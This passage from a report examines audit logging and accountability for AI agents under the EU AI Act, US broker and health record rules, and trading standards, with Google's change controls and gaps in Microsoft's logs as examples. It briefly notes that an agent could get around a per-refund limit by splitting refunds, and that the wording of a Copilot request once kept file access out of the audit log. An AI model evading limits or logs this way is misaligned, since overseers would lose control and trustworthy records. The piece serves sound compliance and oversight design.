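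A firm that deletes users' requests after 90 days to protect privacy may have to keep them longer if they form part of a high-risk system's automatic logs. The data protection website datenschutz-notizen describes the Act's six-month period as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but the Act also allows data protection law to set a different period.

A command log would satisfy much of Article 12 because it automatically records every action that passes through the interface. To identify substantial modifications, the firm also needs to log changes to the model, prompt, grammar and policy rules. Monitoring how well the system works requires data on outcomes, such as complaints and reversed decisions, which usually arrive long after the command.

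A command log supplies less of the evidence for human oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns firms not to treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The evidence it lists includes the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An approval entry would name the worker who approved Keller's suspension, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had trained that worker or whom the worker could have asked for help.

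*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Keller's case fits this description, since the worker approved a command despite a visible warning. But Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and no authority has yet had to decide how much that includes, so the paper's argument is stronger as advice on what firms should log than as a prediction of what the law will require.

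### Standards that are still drafts

Firms will eventually be able to follow a technical standard instead of interpreting Article 12 on their own. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It reached its final draft in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in September.

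Its European companion is prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and that the European one maps the requirements to the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises the European standard, a firm that follows it can be presumed to comply with the provisions the standard covers. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers how to choose events for the log, monitoring by providers and deployers, and the instructions for use.

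iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international standard. Both dates are about six months before the first high-risk duties begin, which leaves little room for delay. Firms can use the drafts to plan their logs now, but a product described as following ISO/IEC 24970 in December 2026 would be following a draft, which provides no presumption of compliance.

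### When a sales page differs from the law

Some advice about the EU AI Act presents good engineering as a legal duty. Jintellar's *EU AI Act*, written for financial firms, lists "tamper-evident records" among the evidence the Act requires, but Article 12 doesn't use those words. The Act's general cybersecurity requirements might support some protection for logs, but they don't prescribe hash chains or signatures. Agent Liability EU says Article 12(1) requires logs to allow later verification of compliance, but that paragraph contains only one sentence, which is about automatic recording.

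Under the EU AI Act, an agent that matches invoices or investigates card fraud doesn't become high-risk merely because a bank uses it. The Act doesn't support the claim in Zirahn's *EU AI Act August 2026* that agentic systems in regulated finance are "almost universally high-risk". The July amendment does mention "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to describe which technologies they can assess.

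The draft format *Agent Audit Trail* requires high-risk systems to log a decision before every outside action. This is a sensible rule, but a firm that skips it could still comply with Article 12.

### Which prompts are records at a US broker

US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, have more specific duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 set out which records they must make and how long they must keep them. For example, they must keep communications about their business for three years. Since 2023 they have been able to store electronic records either in a form nobody can rewrite or in a system with a complete audit trail of every change and deletion. These rules support a vendor's recommendation of tamper-resistant storage, but only for items that count as records.

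Regulators have not decided whether firms must retain AI prompts and outputs, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). FINRA, the industry body that supervises broker-dealers, has so far relied on existing rules. FINRA's *GenAI* explains that those rules are meant to be technologically neutral and that using generative AI can raise questions of supervision, communications and recordkeeping.

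In *AI compliance*, a discussion by Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), three lawyers and a representative of the archiving company Smarsh work through the consequences. Their summary of the legal answer is "it depends". Their examples, together with the SEC's rule on orders, suggest roughly this division:

| Item | Does the firm have to keep it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's message to a customer | almost certainly, as a communication |
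| An order that the assistant places for a customer | yes, as an order record |
| Output that serves as evidence of a compliance check | probably |
| A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere | perhaps not |
| An employee's question to an internal assistant | unsettled |

Plyler (2025) notes that a chatbot's output may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on its audience and distribution, and that each category has its own review and retention requirements.

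The SEC's rule covers every order "whether executed or unexecuted", and a formal command interface lets a firm archive each order command automatically, including those that a policy rule refuses. It is less clear whether the firm must keep a string that the parser rejects, because the string may be too incomplete to count as an order. The conversation leading up to a command may contain the customer's actual instructions, but using a formal interface doesn't determine whether that conversation counts as a record.

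Diana and colleagues report that many financial firms are accepting more risk than usual because their lawyers don't want to hold up the use of AI. Some firms keep conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in their ordinary Microsoft 365 storage for longer than normal instead of moving them to the formal archive. This preserves the evidence in case a regulator asks for it, but it may not satisfy the storage rules if the conversations turn out to count as records. A strict policy is also risky, because employees who can't use an approved assistant may use an unapproved one whose conversations the firm never sees.

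### What FINRA has written about agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes one kind of agent that analyses markets and executes trades with varying levels of human oversight. According to the consultancy iason, the risks identified in the report include auditability, excessive autonomy, agents exceeding their scope, and sensitive data. The suggested controls include restricting access and tracking actions.

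According to Mayer Brown (2025), the examples of monitoring in FINRA's report include logging prompts and outputs and tracking model versions and timestamps. Smarsh's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Identifies AI as Both Opportunity and Risk* similarly tells firms to capture prompts, outputs and version histories, and offers its own archives for storing them. This advice is close to FINRA's examples, but those examples don't establish a rule that every prompt is a record. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* says strong logging is becoming a baseline expectation before any formal rule change. FINRA is still asking firms about their experience with agents to inform future guidance.

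A log of formal commands would be a good way to track actions. The SEC and FINRA will probably care just as much about supervision as about records, and FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. A complete log of unsuitable trades would show both what went wrong and that nobody had stopped it.

### Trading orders in a formal language

Stock markets have the longest experience with software that acts by sending formal messages. Since the 1990s, trading firms have used the Financial Information eXchange protocol, known as FIX. An order in FIX looks roughly like this, with the technical header left out and bars in place of the invisible separators:

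```
35=D | 11=A1042 | 55=XYZ | 54=2 | 38=500 | 40=2 | 44=20.10
```

Each number before an equals sign names a field. This message is a new order (35=D) with the identifier A1042, to sell (54=2) 500 shares of XYZ at 20.10 or more each. Other message types cancel an order, reject it or report a trade.

FIX also numbers the messages in each connection. If a receiver gets message 41 and then message 43, it can detect that message 42 is missing and ask for it to be resent. The resent message has a flag marking it as a possible duplicate, so that the receiver doesn't make the same trade twice. A command interface for an AI assistant could use both features, since neither depends on who or what wrote the message.

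Regulators require trading firms to record the whole life of an order. The SEC's Rule 613, which created the Consolidated Audit Trail, requires firms to report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, so that investigators can follow it from one firm to another. In the EU, firms engaged in high-frequency trading must keep records of every order, cancellation and quotation in time sequence. They must keep these records for five years and synchronise their clocks to within 100 microseconds of standard time.

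The EU records also have separate fields for who made the investment decision and who was responsible for executing it, and either can be a person or an algorithm. This is a good example for AI assistants to follow, because an entry that names only the login would not show whether the worker or the model made the decision. But a language model's identifier is useful only if reviewers can use it to find the exact version and the saved input.

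Such order records would not show the cause of Knight Capital's accident on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server then sent orders it should not have sent. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

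The orders were well formed, and the market executed them. Order records could show which shares Knight had bought and sold, and when. Investigators needed the deployment history of the eight servers to find out why. They also found 97 internal emails, sent before trading opened, that mentioned an error on the system. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A command log has the same limits as the order records, which is a strong reason to keep software versions and warnings in a form that investigators can link to it.

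The SEC already required brokers with direct market access to apply risk limits before orders reach an exchange, and its case against Knight was the first it brought under that rule. The rule also requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control over those limits, with some exceptions. The equivalent for an AI assistant is a policy rule in the execution layer that the model can't change.

### Patient records and medicines

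The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient information, and to assign each user a unique identifier. The rule does not specify which fields to log, so a hospital has to choose them according to its own risks.

Medicine makers follow a more detailed rule, Title 21, Part 11 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records required by the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) other rules, such as manufacturing and trial records. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that software generates independently whenever somebody creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would not generally enforce some of these requirements, including the one on audit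 trails, but firms must still meet the underlying rules for each kind of record.

Part 11 also regulates electronic signatures. Each signature belongs to one individual, so an assistant can propose a change to a batch record but can't supply a required human signature. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The software must link the signature to the record so that nobody can transfer the signature to another record by ordinary means, and the hash that binds an approval to one command could provide that link. Clicking "Approve once" isn't enough by itself, because a signature that doesn't use biometrics needs two identifying components, such as a user name and a password.

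FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, already defines a structure for such records. Its AuditEvent records an event, the people and software involved, which of them initiated it, and the affected data. Its Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, who produced it and on whose behalf.

| Rule or format | What a command log supplies | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
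| HIPAA audit controls | changes, with the user and time | patient data that the harness read without a command, and evidence that someone examined the log |
| Part 11 | the operation, the new value and the time | the old value, and a valid signature with its meaning |
| FHIR AuditEvent | the action, the time and the patient | the person behind a shared login |
| FHIR Provenance | the record that changed | the documents that the model relied on |

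Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to update a patient's file from another hospital's letter, and the assistant writes:

```
ADD ALLERGY PATIENT 'p204' SUBSTANCE 'penicillin' ;
```

If the letter was about another patient, the command and the AuditEvent will both look normal. A Provenance record that identifies the letter lets an investigator find the mistake. The assistant may also have read 30 other documents before it found the letter. HIPAA's rule covers that reading too, but no command records it if the harness placed the documents in the prompt.

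Under FHIR's specification, the application making a change prepares the Provenance record, while the application responding to it often creates the AuditEvent. For an assistant, the harness would usually produce the first record and the hospital's server the second. The hospital can compare the two, much as the support firm can compare its refunds with the payment provider's statement.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

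Rules about logs don't by themselves make anyone responsible for an agent's acts. Australia's parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), and the committee published its final report on 24 November. Recommendation 22, as Neely (2026) summarises it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when agents carry out tasks that would otherwise be that person's or company's responsibility.

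The recommendation concerns liability rather than log formats, and it has no legal force yet. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the government will now consider more than 40 recommendations from the committee. Still, a firm that can't blame the agent has a strong reason to keep proof of what it authorised. Neely would limit detailed records to agents that spend money, commit the business or advise customers, and regards such records as "governance theatre" for an agent that only books meetings or drafts summaries. That division seems reasonable, although booking a medical appointment could matter more than a small purchase.

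Neely also describes a demonstration of AI Passport, which the software company ServiceNow launched in October. An agent allowed to process refunds under $25 completed one for $18, and the software stopped one for $40. The software enforced the limit outside the model, but if the limit applies only to single refunds, an agent could get around it by splitting a larger refund, as with Martin Berg's two refunds of $150.

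### Assistants with a small set of commands

In customer service, some companies already use models that write commands instead of acting directly. The company Rasa calls its system CALM, short for Conversational AI with Language Models. Its researchers described the approach in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024). Developers write each business process as a "flow", and the model translates the conversation into a few commands that start, continue or cancel flows. For the support worker's request, the commands might be:

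```
StartFlow(suspend_account)
SetSlot(username, martin)
```

A "slot" is a piece of information that the flow needs. Ordinary software follows the flow, asks for any missing information and calls the code that changes the account. The model can't skip a confirmation step the developers built into the flow, because it doesn't decide the order of the steps.

CALM also has a Clarify command, but it chooses between flows, for example when "cancel it" could refer to an order or a subscription. To settle which Martin the worker means, the developers have to add a step to the flow that looks up both customers and asks.

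The command log also provides only part of the evidence in this design. `StartFlow(suspend_account)` shows that a process began, but the suspension happens later, in code that the flow calls. An auditor needs to connect the two and know which version of the flow was in use at the time. Rasa's software makes this easier by keeping each conversation as a sequence of events. But its default store has kept these events only in memory, so a restart erases them unless the firm has configured a database.

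Duane Morris cites a June 2026 KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting AI agents. A pilot may involve only drafting, so the figure doesn't show how many banks let a model act or what they record when it does.

A closer parallel in finance is Risk Agents, a framework that engineers at the payments company Cash App built for financial compliance. Sterling describes it as "near-isomorphic" to Agentic Redux, the propose-and-adjudicate design that began in healthcare billing. The two teams worked independently, which is some evidence that the design suits work that needs an ordered record of decisions, but it doesn't show that either company's records have satisfied a regulator.

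### How Google controls changes by its own engineers

Internal tools pose the same problem when a skilled employee, rather than a model, types the command. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes Zero Touch Production, a programme that stops engineers from logging in to a live system and changing it directly. Instead, automation makes the change, software checks it in advance, or an engineer uses an emergency procedure that leaves an audit record. Google estimated that the approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

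One of the tools is a proxy that runs command-line programs for engineers. When an engineer sends a command, the proxy checks it against a policy, gets another person's approval if the policy requires it, logs the request and runs the program. In the book's example, members of an administrators' group may run Google's cluster-management tool only if a member of a senior administrators' group approves. The policy file also contains a small test of its own rules.

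The example policy permits any command that the cluster tool accepts, so the proxy controls access but doesn't limit which commands can be run. A reviewer still has to understand a general and powerful tool. The proxy's main strength is that all routine changes go through it, and a firm could combine this with a smaller set of commands for its AI assistant. Google also acknowledges that the proxy can fail and block everyone's work, or become a target for attackers. This is one reason to have an emergency route and to review every use of it.

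The programme covered people and conventional automation, so the 13% isn't an estimate for AI agents. The controls should still transfer well, because the proxy treats a dangerous command the same way whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

### Gaps in vendors' logs

Many firms rely on a vendor's audit log instead of writing their own, and such logs have had serious gaps. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a company file without leaving the usual record of opening it if the user asked for no link to the file. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025, but Korman criticised it for not notifying customers, whose older logs might be incomplete.

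The failure matters especially for AI assistants because the wording of a request changed what the log contained. The component that opens a file should record the access, so that the record doesn't depend on how the model presents its answer. A firm can test this by asking its assistant in several ways to read a marked file and checking that each access appears in the log.

Other gaps in the records have nothing to do with AI. Between 2 and 19 September 2024, Microsoft lost some customers' security logs, including sign-in records, because of a fault in its monitoring software. Customers could not have prevented the loss by changing their settings, but a firm that kept its own count of sign-ins or commands could have noticed that Microsoft's totals were too low.

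Sometimes the record exists only for customers who have chosen or paid for it. In 2023 the US State Department used a log of individual message access to discover that intruders were reading its email. Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive plans at the time, and later extended it to more customers. On Amazon's cloud service, the standard audit log records changes to the storage system by default, but customers have to switch on logging for reads of individual files. If a firm hasn't done so, an AI assistant could read a thousand customer documents without leaving an entry for any of them in the log the firm plans to show its auditor.
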